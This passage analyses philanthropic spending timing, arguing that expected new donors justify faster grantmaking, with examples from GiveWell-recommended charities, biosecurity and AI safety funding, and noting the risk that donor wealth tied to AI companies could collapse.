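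Because grants have diminishing returns, a funder should spend faster when it learns that others are about to give. Suppose a funder has $2 billion to divide between 2026 and 2028, with equally good opportunities in both years. If it is the only donor, it should spend $1 billion in each. If it learns that others will add $1 billion in 2028, it should spend $1.5 billion in 2026 and keep $500 million for 2028, so that the field receives $1.5 billion in each year. Its 2026 spending rises by half, although the opportunities are the same and the original plan was right when the funder made it.

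Global health offers a comparison. In 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that it would cut its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, after its assets had fallen and GiveWell had found other large donors. In 2026 it raised the figure to $1 billion. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) attributes the latest increase to expected growth in funding from Good Ventures and others, and to the wish to create opportunities that later donors can expand. These are mostly well-tested health programmes, and the rise in their budget can be explained without past neglect. Biosecurity grants have also grown at least fivefold since 2024. When spending rises in several unrelated fields at once, shared causes such as larger assets and expected donors probably explain much of the increase, and more of it than regret about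 AI does.

One of Coefficient Giving's arguments does apply to the past: money that organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This was also true in 2019, so a funder that expected governments to want help by the mid-2020s would have had reason to fund growth sooner. Open Philanthropy predicted such demand when it launched CSET but gave no date. The argument therefore supports earlier spending but does not establish how much earlier or on which organisations.

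The new forecasts could also prove wrong. In the FTX years Open Philanthropy relied on billions that never came. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the newer donors, have much of their wealth tied to AI. By the time he published in November, Anthropic had gone public, so one condition of Berger's forecast had been met. If share prices collapse, organisations that tripled in size on the promise of new donors will have to shrink, and people will say that Coefficient Giving spent too fast in 2026.
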